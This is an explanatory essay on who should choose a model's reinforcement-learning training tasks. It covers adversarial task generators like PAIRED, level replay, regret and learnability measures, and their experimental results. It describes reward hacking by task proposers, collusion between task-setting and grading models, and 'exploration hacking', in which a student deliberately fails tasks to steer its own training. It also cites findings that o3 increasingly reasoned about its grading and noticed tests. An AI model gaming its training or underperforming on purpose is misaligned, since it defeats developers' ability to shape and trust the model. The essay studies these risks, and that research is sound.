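# Who should control a model's training tasks when the model might exploit the choice

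## What it means for a model to choose training tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. For a language model, a task usually consists of an instruction and an automatic grader. The instruction might be to repair a program so that its tests pass, or to build a spreadsheet table that matches a reference. For a simulated robot, the task might be to reach a goal in a maze. Developers repeat this process over thousands of tasks. The training distribution is the set of tasks and how often each appears, and the student is the model that learns from it.

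The distribution does more than supply practice. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training methods, write the goal of training in its simplest form as

maximise E[R(q, a)], with q drawn from Π and a drawn from π(· | q),

where Π is the training distribution, q a task, π the student, a its answer and R the score. The best student is by definition the one with the highest average score on tasks from Π, and the formula contains no other description of what the developers want. Whoever sets Π has settled a good part of what the model will become.

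Π also determines how much the student learns. Many language model developers use GRPO, an algorithm that samples several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 (a success scores 1 and a failure 0). Each success is then 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it, so the student shifts towards what the successful attempts did. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the student learns nothing. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) shows that, for pass/fail scores, the size of the update scales with the square root of p(1-p), where p is the solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The update therefore shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

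### Why hand-made tasks run short

Humans are the obvious candidates to choose the tasks, but they are expensive. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI in early 2026, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task and describe task-making as a key bottleneck. They also report that managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them.

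Many existing tasks are also useless for training a strong model. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) pooled about 78,000 publicly available mathematics problems and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, try each one eight times. The model failed every attempt on 6.3% of the problems, had mixed results on 12.2%, and solved the remaining 81.5% every time. Roughly 88% of the problems therefore gave it nothing to learn from, mostly because they were too easy. In a smaller comparison, training on 862 problems with mixed results produced a better model than training on the full set of 6,922 problems they were drawn from.

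A developer also cannot sort the problems by difficulty just once, because difficulty depends on the task, the model and the token budget, and the model changes with every update. When Lu and colleagues raised the answer limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) on a harder subset of the same collection, the share of problems the model never solved fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) add a more speculative worry in *Absolute Zero*, that if models come to surpass people, tasks that people write may have little left to teach them. Matching task difficulty to the model is already a problem, whether or not they are right.

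Robotics has a different shortage, of tasks that cover the range of situations a robot might face. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must pick objects out of a warehouse bin. Nobody can list every way the objects might lie, but a developer can easily say which features vary and leave a procedure to fill in the values.

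### Who else can choose

The simplest such procedure is domain randomisation, which draws tasks at random from a fixed distribution, whatever the student can do. It has nothing to gain from the choice, which is an advantage, but it also doesn't adapt to the student, and blocks scattered at random over a grid rarely form anything like a maze.

A proposer is a model that creates tasks for the student, and it can adapt. If its reward rises when the student does badly by some measure, it is an adversary. The simplest kind, the worst-case or minimax adversary, looks for the task on which the student scores lowest. Another kind looks for tasks with high regret, which is the best achievable score on a task minus the student's score. Dennis and colleagues trace these approaches, along with domain randomisation, to old proposals for deciding under ignorance. Domain randomisation corresponds to Laplace's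 principle of insufficient reason, the worst-case adversary to Wald's maximin rule, and the regret-seeking adversary, including their own algorithm PAIRED, to Savage's minimax regret.

The proposer may instead be a teacher, a separate model meant to help the student learn, or it may be the student itself. In Absolute Zero, for example, one model both writes coding problems and solves them.

Every learned proposer needs its own reward, which is hard to design because someone has to express as a number what makes a task worth setting.

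### Five tasks and four ways to score them

This example has five tasks, each with the student's solve rate p and the best rate that any policy (a way of behaving, here a possible student) could achieve. On the last task, the student must guess the result of an unpredictable coin toss.

| Task | p | Best achievable | 1-p | Regret | p(1-p) | 1-p, but zero if p is 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
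| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-learned | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Hard but feasible | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A proposer under training drifts towards the tasks that earn it the most reward. If its reward is 1-p, as for the worst-case adversary, where p is the solver's success rate, those are impossible tasks. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) saw this in *No Regrets*, using a simulator for robot navigation. Choosing levels by 1-p worked well when they allowed only solvable levels, and poorly when they lifted that restriction. Rewarding the proposer with p instead doesn't help, because it will then keep setting tasks the solver has already mastered.

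True regret does much better. It ranks the hard but feasible task first and the half-learned task second, and it gives the other three a score of zero, so no useless task is selected. The order of the first two is debatable, since a student that succeeds once in ten attempts has few successes to learn from.

The quantity p(1-p), called learnability, reverses that order. Rutherford and colleagues justify it as expected improvement, where p is how likely the student is to have a success to learn from and 1-p is how much room it has left to improve. But the room left is 1-p only if a perfect score is possible. On the coin flip, the student has already reached the ceiling of 0.5, yet learnability is 0.25, the same as for the half-learned task and the highest value in the column. The paper limits its method to deterministic tasks with pass/fail outcomes, which excludes coin flips by assumption.

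Absolute Zero rewards its proposer by the rule in the last column. The rule gives no reward for impossible or mastered tasks, but the coin flip again ties with the half-learned task, at 0.5. The hard but feasible task scores higher, at 0.9, yet a proposer can get the same reward from a different game of chance. If it asks the student to guess the roll of a ten-sided die, p is 0.1, the best achievable rate is also 0.1, and the reward is 0.9.

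Curiosity researchers described this trap years ago and called it the noisy TV. If a learner's reward is its own surprise, a screen that changes at random should hold its attention indefinitely. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this thought experiment by adding a television to a maze, along with an action for changing the channel, and confirmed that randomness could be a problem for such learners.

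Regret usually can't be calculated directly, because it requires the best achievable score, which nobody knows for most interesting tasks. Practical methods substitute the best score seen so far. PAIRED subtracts the student's average score from the highest score of a second agent, and a later method called MaxMC subtracts the student's expected score from the highest score on record for the task. On a coin flip, the highest score on record soon reaches 1, because the chance that eight guesses are all wrong is only 1 in 256. Estimated regret is then 1 - 0.5 = 0.5, so the coin flip looks the same as the half-learned task, and training cannot reduce the estimate.

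Even true regret on a coin flip depends partly on where the designer draws the boundary of a task. It can be zero only if the coin lands after the task begins. If "the coin shows heads" and "the coin shows tails" count as two separate tasks, and the student can't see which one it faces, the best policy for each task scores 1, the student scores 0.5, and training can't close the gap. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls this irreducible regret. Its example is a pair of T-shaped mazes that look identical to the student but require different choices. Each has a regret of 1.0, while a set of ordinary mazes, which the student could still learn, has at most 0.9. A chooser that maximises regret therefore ends up dividing all its time between the two T-mazes.

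### Three failures

The impossible task is unsolvable, meaning that no policy can succeed on it. Some authors also use "unsolvable" for any problem that a particular student has not solved. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) uses it for 147 of 2,000 competition problems that a small model failed 64 times in a row, and then shows that guidance from a teacher can turn such problems into useful training material. A developer can't tell a problem like that from one with a misprint by looking only at the solve rate.

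The coin flip is a degenerate task, meaning that it earns the proposer a reward but teaches the student nothing the designer wants. Real cases are less clear-cut. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) considers a proposer whose reward is 1-2|p-0.5|, where p is the student's success rate, so the reward peaks when the student succeeds half the time. It reports that such a proposer frequently writes ill-posed or unsolvable tasks to fake difficulty. A strictly unsolvable task has p = 0 and would earn nothing under that formula. The tasks that earn a reward are presumably the ill-posed ones, where the instruction is so vague or the grader so erratic that a competent answer passes about half the time.

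Collusion is behaviour by two trained roles that raises their rewards but works against the designer's goals, whether or not it is intentional. Yang and colleagues describe one way this can happen, in which the model that generates tasks and the model that grades them settle on conventions that agree with each other but are wrong by any outside standard. As a result, scores rise while nothing inside the training loop detects the error.

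Degenerate tasks and collusion are both forms of reward hacking, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines as improving a measured objective "by exploiting omissions or artifacts rather than improving the intended outcome". *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) narrows the term to exploits of the reward or measurement mechanism itself. Reward hacking doesn't require a proposer. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentions models that, when told to fix a bug, look up the fix in later versions of the same code. A learned proposer adds a second reward that can also be hacked.

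### Two senses of "exploit"

When people worry that a model might exploit its control over training tasks, they can mean two rather different things.

On the first reading, optimisation drifts into a loophole. The worst-case adversary that walls off the goal of a maze produced some hard mazes and some impossible ones. The impossible ones received higher rewards, so the training updates made them more likely. This required no plan and no representation of the training run. The natural remedies are better rewards and better filters.

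In the second reading, the student acts on knowledge of how it is trained. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that strategically alters what it tries during training to influence the result. This is intentional by definition, whereas reward hacking need not be. Adaptive task selection would give such a student another way to influence its training. Under any rule that assigns zero to tasks with p = 0, it could remove a kind of task from its training by deliberately failing every task of that kind. Its record would be the same as that of a student that couldn't do those tasks.

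Models do reason about their training. OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, found that during a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, the company's o3 model reasoned increasingly about how its environment rewards, grades or oversees it. In alignment tests, its explicit remarks that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very rare over the same period, so this is evidence that the model knows about its training, but not yet that it exploits that knowledge. Developers may not be able to tell the difference from behaviour alone, because models can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, gives the example of a game-playing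 agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. Because the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, the agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin.

### Five views and two disputes

Defenders of a learned adversary think that rewarding it with a good enough measure of regret can lead it to propose tasks that help the student improve. Others would generate tasks at random and add only a rule for selecting among them, so that there is no proposer to go wrong. A third group wants the student to set its own tasks, because they think no other source will keep pace with it. Those who favor a separate teacher start from a limitation that applies to every column in the table. *CompassPlay* (2026) observes that tasks with the same success rate can exercise different skills and contribute unequally to the performance the designer wants. Some researchers care less about who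 proposes tasks than about the gate, a check outside the trained models that decides which proposed tasks enter training. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) treats the gate as a separate part of the system from the proposer and the student.

People who share one of these views can still disagree about two issues. The first is whether task-setters and students really collude, and whether it matters that they share a reward or even the same weights. The second is automated red-teaming, in which a proposer writes prompts meant to make the student misbehave and the student trains to resist them. The student can become very good at resisting these attacks but remain vulnerable to ones the proposer had no reason to write.

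## The case for a learned adversary

Dennis and colleagues blame the worst-case adversary's drift towards impossible tasks on its reward, and they still think a learned adversary can safely choose the training tasks. If its reward were regret, the adversary could gain only by finding tasks that some policy can do and the student can't. Those are roughly the tasks a good teacher would choose, even though the adversary isn't rewarded for helping the student learn.

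The developer only has to specify which features of the environment vary, and the adversary chooses their values. Dennis and colleagues call this unsupervised environment design, and later papers call each completed environment a level. Dennis and colleagues concede that the method may be unnecessary if the developer has an accurate model of the conditions the student will face or can easily list the important cases.

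*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) extends the argument to games with several players, where the training method picks an opponent as well as a level, and justifies the choice of regret in the same way.

### How PAIRED works

The second agent that PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) uses to estimate regret is called the antagonist, and it trains on the same levels as the student. The name is a little misleading, since the antagonist never interferes with the student. Its job is to show that a level is solvable. Each round of training has four steps:

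1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The student and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm subtracts the student's average score from the antagonist's best score. The difference is the estimated regret.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, the student receives the same number with a minus sign, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates all three.

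If the adversary walls off the goal of a maze, both agents score 0 and the adversary earns 0. If it builds an empty room that both agents cross easily, it earns close to 0. If the antagonist's best attempt scores 0.7 and the student never reaches the goal, the adversary earns 0.7.

Dennis and colleagues don't always follow step 4 exactly. They found that the student and the antagonist learned more complex behavior when each trained on its ordinary score in the maze and only the adversary trained on regret. They attribute this to regret being a noisy signal for the two agents, because it depends on the other agent's performance, which an agent can't see or control. They used regret for all three models in the transfer tests described below.

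Among the levels that the student fails, PAIRED rewards the adversary more for the easier ones, which Dennis and colleagues count as an advantage. In their mazes, reaching the goal earns 1 - 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), so faster successes score higher. With 250 steps allowed, an antagonist that needs 50 steps scores 0.82 and one that needs 150 steps scores 0.46. If the student fails both mazes, the adversary earns nearly twice as much for the shorter one. Once the student learns the shorter maze, the regret there disappears and the adversary has to build something harder. This should produce a curriculum that stays just ahead of the student, even though the adversary is never given a definition of difficulty.

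### The theorem and its assumption

The aim of all this is a minimax-regret policy. To find one, take each possible policy, look up the level on which its regret is largest, and choose the policy for which that largest regret is smallest:

π* minimises, over all policies π, the maximum over levels θ of Regret(π, θ).

Dennis and colleagues show why a minimax-regret policy is worth having. Suppose that every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, that scores within each class differ by less than the gap between the classes, and that some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Then every minimax-regret policy also succeeds on all of those levels, because failing even one would give it a regret at least as large as the gap, while the policy that succeeds on all of them has a maximum regret smaller than the gap.

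Other rules lack this property. Suppose policy A scores 0 on each of two levels, while policy B scores 100 on the first and -1 on the second, which no policy can solve. A worst-case rule chooses A because its lowest score is 0 and B's is -1. Minimax regret chooses B, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for A. Averaging over random levels can also favor the wrong policy. Suppose there are five levels, and a score of 75 or more counts as success. A policy that scores 75 on every level always succeeds, but it ranks below one that scores 100 on four levels and fails the fifth with a 0, because that policy averages 80.

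The guarantee doesn't strictly cover the mazes in which Dennis and colleagues tested their method. Success in those mazes earns anything from 0.1 to almost 1 and failure earns 0, so scores for success vary by far more than the gap of 0.1 between the slowest success and a failure.

PAIRED's main theorem guarantees that the student has a minimax-regret policy under two conditions. The student, the antagonist and the adversary must be in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own behavior. The antagonist and adversary must also be *jointly* making their best response to the student. The proof merges the antagonist and the adversary into a single player that gains exactly what the student loses. This makes the game a two-player zero-sum game, so the result follows from the standard minimax theorem.

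The word "jointly" matters because it rules out a bad equilibrium. Suppose there are only two tasks, A and B, and the student and the antagonist have both learned A but not B. The adversary always sets A, and regret is zero. The adversary gains nothing by switching to B, because the antagonist would fail it too. The antagonist gains nothing by learning B, because the adversary never sets it, and the student has no incentive to learn it either. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the student never learns B. If the adversary and the antagonist could change together, one setting B and the other learning it, regret would rise and both would gain, so this would no longer be an equilibrium.

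Without it, Dennis and colleagues can still prove that in any Nash equilibrium the student does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The student can always copy the antagonist, which would bring regret to zero, so at equilibrium the regret on the adversary's chosen level can't be above zero. The adversary chose that level because no other level would give higher regret, so regret is zero or less on every level, which means that the antagonist never outscores the student. How useful this result is depends on how good the antagonist is. In the example with A and B, it holds but is of very little use, since neither agent can do B.

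Dennis and colleagues also ran variants of PAIRED in which the adversary has no fixed partner. One treats whichever of two agents is currently doing better as the antagonist, and another takes the best performer from a population. Students trained with these variants did better on difficult test mazes than students trained on random levels or by a worst-case adversary, but the variants did worse than the original and showed no gain in complexity. A fixed partner therefore seems to help, at least in mazes, but it also means that two trained models are both rewarded for keeping the student behind.

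### Mazes and a hopping robot

The main experiments used a grid with 169 free squares. The adversary placed the student's starting point, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks. The student saw only a small patch of squares around itself. As training went on, PAIRED's adversary built mazes with increasingly long routes to the goal. PAIRED's students solved longer routes than students that trained on random levels or against a worst-case adversary.

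Dennis and colleagues then tested the students on human-designed mazes that none of them had trained on, with ten attempts for each of five random seeds. On a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED's students succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for students trained by the worst-case adversary and 0% for those trained on random levels. On a harder one called Maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. The ranking is clear, but 18% is nine successes in 50 attempts, and PAIRED's students failed most attempts on both mazes.

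PAIRED's results also depended on how the adversary built its mazes. In another version, the adversary went through the grid square by square, placing the start, the goal, a block or nothing on each. The average route that students could solve was about 2 squares long, compared with about 15 in the version above. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary working this way produces mostly impossible mazes. Both agents fail these, so the estimated regret is zero and the adversary gets no signal about how to make solvable ones. The developer therefore has to make sure that an untrained adversary sometimes produces a solvable maze by chance.

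The other test used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The adversary applied extra forces to its joints, and Dennis and colleagues raised the maximum force from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over the first 300 rounds of training. From then on, the worst-case adversary could make the task impossible, and the student's reward fell to zero and stayed there. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible without anyone limiting it. Its student also performed better when Dennis and colleagues changed the robot's mass and the friction of the ground.

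In the hopper test, the adversary chose its forces without seeing what the robot was doing, and it applied the same forces to both agents. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a less successful robotics trial in which PAIRED's adversary could change a joint's resistance during an attempt. The adversary appeared to tell the two agents apart and make the task harder for the student.

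### Stuck on round tracks

PAIRED can fail badly even when every task is possible. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, trained it on CarRacing, a driving game seen from above. The driver earns reward for each new piece of track it covers and loses a little at every time step. The adversary places 12 control points, from which the game draws a closed-loop track.

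Early in training, the adversary found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the student couldn't. The tracks became much simpler after about 2 million steps, but the student's scores stayed flat while the antagonist kept scoring well. After 5 million steps, the student still couldn't drive simple round tracks, which the antagonist drove easily after training on the same tracks with the same learning algorithm.

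Some invented numbers show why the adversary didn't move on. Let a perfect drive score 1.

| Situation | Antagonist | Student | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winding track | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Round track | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Round track, if the student learned it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The adversary earns twice as much from the round track as from the winding one, so training pushes it towards round tracks. If the student then learned to drive them, regret on them would drop to zero and the winding track would become the better choice for the adversary. This is the curriculum Dennis and colleagues intended. But the student stays at 0.1, so the adversary keeps earning 0.8 from the round track indefinitely.

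The adversary did roughly what its designers wanted and found the easiest tasks that the student fails. The tasks were solvable and the regret was real, but the assumption that a student will learn a task because it is within reach was wrong. Mediratta and colleagues take the case as evidence that the order of tasks matters a great deal, and that a bad early sequence can leave a student unable to learn anything afterwards. The outcome also fits the definition of collusion, since the adversary and the antagonist kept their rewards high in a way that worked against the designer's goal, though nothing suggests that either intended this.

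None of this contradicts the theorems. The student could have done better by copying the antagonist, so the three models weren't in equilibrium. But the weaker proof relies only on the student's ability to copy the antagonist, and nothing in PAIRED makes it do so.

### Entropy collapse, and two repairs

The adversary can also get stuck because its own task is hard to learn. In a maze, it makes dozens of choices among 169 squares before it receives a single reward for the whole design, so it can't easily learn which blocks raised the reward. The student and the antagonist are also both changing, so the same maze earns a different reward at different times. Mediratta and colleagues found that under these conditions the adversary's policy often narrowed to a few designs before training ended, which is known as entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices. It is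 about 5.1 (the natural logarithm of 169) for a policy that picks each of the 169 squares equally often, and 0 for one that always picks the same square. In the mazes, the adversary drifted towards nearly empty grids, which taught the student little about finding its way around walls.

They tried two main repairs. The simpler one is an entropy bonus, which adds a small multiple of the policy's entropy to its training objective. They applied it to the adversary and both agents. In the earlier PAIRED settings for these games, that multiple was zero.

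The other repair penalizes the student at regular intervals for the difference between its action probabilities and the antagonist's, so it learns to drive partly by copying an agent that already can. In the weaker proof, the student has the option of copying the antagonist, and here it is trained to do so. In a two-way version, the antagonist also copies the student.

The table shows the average score on 20 tracks modeled on real Formula 1 circuits (ten seeds) and the success rate on 12 test mazes (five seeds). The two maze columns differ in how many blocks the adversary could use during training. The last row shows the best competing method, which replays or edits random levels and has no learned adversary.

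| Method | CarRacing | Mazes, 25 blocks | Mazes, 0 to 60 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| One-way imitation | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| Two-way imitation | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| One-way imitation and entropy bonus | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| Two-way imitation and entropy bonus | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Best rival | 531 | 64% | 61% |

The entropy bonus accounted for most of the improvement and was the only single repair that helped in all three columns. Imitation alone left the driver far behind the rival and made results slightly worse in the 25-block mazes. The best combination for CarRacing was mediocre for mazes. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the two agents score about the same in sparse mazes, so there is little worth copying. Two-way imitation may also make the agents so alike that the gap between them, the adversary's only source of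 reward, nearly vanishes.

It seems that PAIRED can be repaired, but that a developer has to find out by trial which repair a given environment needs. Mediratta and colleagues did this by checking performance on three of the 20 tracks and three of the 12 mazes. Those tracks and mazes also count towards the averages above, so the averages for the repaired versions are probably slightly too high.

Their best maze result came from a version that keeps the antagonist and drops the adversary. It edits existing levels at random, scores them by the gap between antagonist and student, and adds one-way imitation. This version solved 79% of attempts over ten seeds, against 75% for the rival. That difference is small compared with the variation in the rival's own score, which was 61% in the five-seed comparison. Still, the result suggests that in mazes the antagonist's estimate of regret contributed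 more than the adversary's skill at building levels. The antagonist is still a second agent to train, which *PACE* (2026) describes as the inefficiency that replay methods were meant to remove.

A more radical response is to stop rewarding the gap. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) reward a learned generator for the student's improvement on a fixed set of evaluation tasks, and reduce the reward if the improvement is uneven. The generator would then get nothing for a round track that the student never masters, unless the track taught the student something else. Much of what regret determined before now depends on the evaluation tasks, which Li and colleagues sample at random from the range of possible settings before training begins.

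### Regret that training cannot reduce

Beukman and colleagues raise an objection that would apply even if every model learned perfectly. Some levels, like their two T-mazes, have irreducible regret. Once the student's largest regret is as low as it can go, minimax regret treats all policies with that same largest regret as equally good, however badly some of them do on every other level.

Their lever game shows how bad this can get. The student chooses among 64 levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the rest give -1. It can see which lever is right on some levels, but on the others the answer is hidden and the rewards are ten times as large. When the answer is hidden, the student can only guess, for an average reward of 10 × (1/64 - 63/64), or about -9.7. Pulling the right lever would score 10, so regret can't fall below about 19.7. A student that guesses even when it can see the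 answer has a regret of only about 2 on those levels. An adversary that maximises regret therefore sets hidden-answer levels almost exclusively. The student hardly ever trains with a visible answer and fails to use one in testing, even though its policy satisfies minimax regret.

The proposed refinement, which Beukman and colleagues call Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, breaks these ties by playing the game in rounds. The first round is the ordinary game. The algorithm then freezes the student's behavior in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary chose, and removes those levels from the adversary's options. In the next round, the adversary looks for the highest regret among the remaining levels, and the student may change its behavior only in new situations. The rounds continue until no levels are left.

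Regret on the earlier levels can't change, because the student's behavior there is frozen. The largest regret on the remaining levels can't rise, because the student can always leave its policy as it was. That maximum may not fall as far as it could, though, since a remaining level can look just like an earlier one at the start, and the student has to keep its old behavior while they look the same.

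In the lever game, a student that trained this way used the visible answers perfectly and did no worse on the hidden ones. Beukman and colleagues also tested four simulated robot bodies on a mixture of walking tasks and tasks that required an action the student could not know. In later tests of plain walking, students that had trained on the highest-regret levels scored -50, -19, 67 and 126 on the four bodies, while students trained with the refinement scored 257, 321, 193 and 344.

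Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that they built these environments to contain irreducible regret. They say it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate to lead the adversary to it. This is an awkward defense of the status quo, because it implies that more accurate estimates would make the problem worse. The refinement also requires knowing which situations each level can produce, which they could calculate exactly in small environments but few developers could calculate in a realistic one. And because they used true regret to choose levels from a stored collection, their experiments are evidence against regret as an objective, but weaker evidence about PAIRED's particular estimate of it.

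### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Both of PAIRED's results assume an equilibrium, but neither shows that training will reach one. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue that it probably won't. The original analysis treats the game as a finite table of payoffs, with one row for each deterministic policy, but the real players are neural networks that choose their actions partly at random. Optimising their parameters is a nonconvex-nonconcave problem, meaning that the student and the adversary each face a landscape with many separate hills and valleys. No general theorem guarantees that two players who each follow the local slope in such a landscape will converge.

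Monette and colleagues get a guarantee by simplifying the adversary. In their method it no longer builds levels. It has a fixed list of them, and it learns only how often to set each one. If x stands for the student's parameters, yᵢ for the probability of setting level i and sᵢ(x) for the student's regret on it, the student minimises and the adversary maximises

Σ yᵢ sᵢ(x) + αH(y),

where H(y) is the entropy of the adversary's choices and α sets how much it counts. For any given student, the adversary's best choice is to weight each level in proportion to exp(sᵢ/α). With three levels whose regrets are 0.8, 0.5 and 0, and α at 0.25, the adversary would set them about 75%, 22% and 3% of the time. If α were 0.05, the first level would take up more than 99%. The entropy term therefore stops the adversary from fixing on a single level. It also gives the adversary's side of the landscape a single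 peak, and this is what makes the proof possible.

Monette and colleagues prove that if the adversary learns much faster than the student, training will at some point reach a policy that small changes can hardly improve, even against the adversary's best response. This is the first convergence guarantee in the field, but a very different policy might still be better, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training ends with the policy it describes. It also assumes a fixed list of levels and a score that sets the student and the adversary directly against each other, as regret does.

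In practice they relaxed several of these conditions because doing so improved the results. Their method beat earlier ones in two of three environments. The largest gain came in XLand-Minigrid, a collection of grid-world tasks, but only when they replaced regret with learnability, p(1-p), which the theorem doesn't cover. But in ordinary mazes, where they could calculate regret exactly, the version that used it did by far the best on the hardest solvable levels. Minimax regret is meant to protect against the worst cases, so this is perhaps the best evidence for using regret as an objective when it can be measured.

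A fixed list doesn't help if the important levels aren't on it, so there is still a case for a generator that builds its own. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, give the example of mazes with a locked door and a key. In most random mazes, the student can walk around the door and ignore the key. Only a very small share require it to fetch the key first, and those are potentially the hardest to learn. Such levels become harder to find by random sampling as the grid gets larger.

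Their generator builds each part of the maze only when it comes into the student's view. It can then receive a reward for each part based on what the student does next, rather than a single reward for the whole maze, which eases the credit problem behind PAIRED's difficulties. It also doesn't build parts that the student never sees. Unlike the adversary in the robotics trial that went wrong, which also reacted to the student in mid-attempt, this generator has no antagonist to favor.

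Without an antagonist, the method needs another estimate of regret, so Mead and colleagues use the student's own predictions of its score. For example, a student might expect to score 0.2 at the start of a maze, raise that prediction to 0.8 when it picks up the key, and then wander off and fail. If the prediction of 0.8 was right, a better policy could have scored at least 0.8, so the regret is at least 0.6. Estimates based on the best score so far would miss this, because the student has never succeeded. With both changes, the generator matched or beat replay methods in small environments, which earlier learned generators had failed to do, and did substantially better than replay methods in large ones.

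The student's predictions can be too optimistic. If it wrongly predicts a score of 0.8 in a maze with no way out, the generator gets a high reward for an impossible maze, which PAIRED's antagonist was meant to prevent. Mead and colleagues therefore add a rule that sets the score to zero for any level the student has never solved. This removes the reward for impossible levels, but also for feasible levels that the student hasn't solved yet.

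## The case for random tasks with a selection rule

Mediratta and colleagues got their best maze result when they replaced PAIRED's adversary with random edits to levels. Other researchers never train a model to generate tasks. They draw levels at random or make small random changes to existing ones, then use a fixed formula to pick the levels the student trains on.

One argument for random tasks is that a random generator has no reward to exploit. Selection also adapts faster than a learned adversary, because a program can re-rank stored levels as soon as the student's results change, while the adversary changes only through many small updates. The weakness is that the ranking formula has to judge a level from the student's own results and may measure the wrong thing.

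### Prioritized Level Replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced the basic method. It repeats four steps:

1. A program decides at random whether to draw a new level or replay an old one.
2. The student plays the level and trains on the experience.
3. The program scores the level by the average size of the student's prediction errors during the attempt.
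4. The program ranks all stored levels by score. Levels with a high rank are more likely to come up for replay, and so are levels that the student hasn't played for a long time.

The errors in step 3 come from the student's value function, which predicts at each moment how much reward is still to come. Jiang and colleagues reason that these predictions are mostly right on levels the student has mastered, where the function predicts success, and on levels far beyond its ability, where the function predicts failure. The predictions are often wrong on levels the student solves only sometimes, so large errors should mark the edge of its ability. Jiang and colleagues add that a suitable score should fall as the student revisits a level. This score wouldn't fall if the outcome depended on a coin flip, because practice doesn't make the coin more predictable.

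Step 4 includes a level's age because the student has changed since old scores were measured. In the best settings, 90% of the weight depended on score and 10% on age, and replay helped only when both were used. The score part was proportional to 1/k¹⁰, where k is the level's rank by score, so the top level got about 90% of replays until its score changed.

The main test was Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. Students trained on 200 levels of each game and were tested on new ones. Replay raised the average test score by 28% compared with drawing levels uniformly, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. In one set of grid mazes, a student that replayed from a stock of 6,000 levels did better than one that drew uniformly from about 4 billion. The replay student's training levels also became harder over time, although the program had no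 information about their difficulty.

### Why the student should train on less

In this original version, the student trains on every level it plays, including random levels that the selection rule has not yet picked. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can make the student less robust. The paper models the method as a game in which the student has two teachers, one that picks levels at random and one that picks those with the highest regret. The best response to both may be a compromise, in which the student gives up some performance on difficult levels to do better on typical random ones.

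They prove that, in equilibrium, the student's largest regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − s),

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible scores and s is the share of training that uses selected levels. If scores run from 0 to 1 and s is 0.5, the bound is 1. That is no guarantee at all, because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. At s = 0.95 the bound is 0.1, and at s = 1 it is zero, which gives the student the same minimax-regret policy that PAIRED's theorem promises.

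The robust variant therefore trains the student only on replayed levels. The student still plays new random levels so the program can score them, but it doesn't update its policy afterwards. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the prediction-error score with two estimates of regret. One is MaxMC, which uses the highest score on record. The other, positive value loss, counts only the moments when an attempt went better than the student had predicted.

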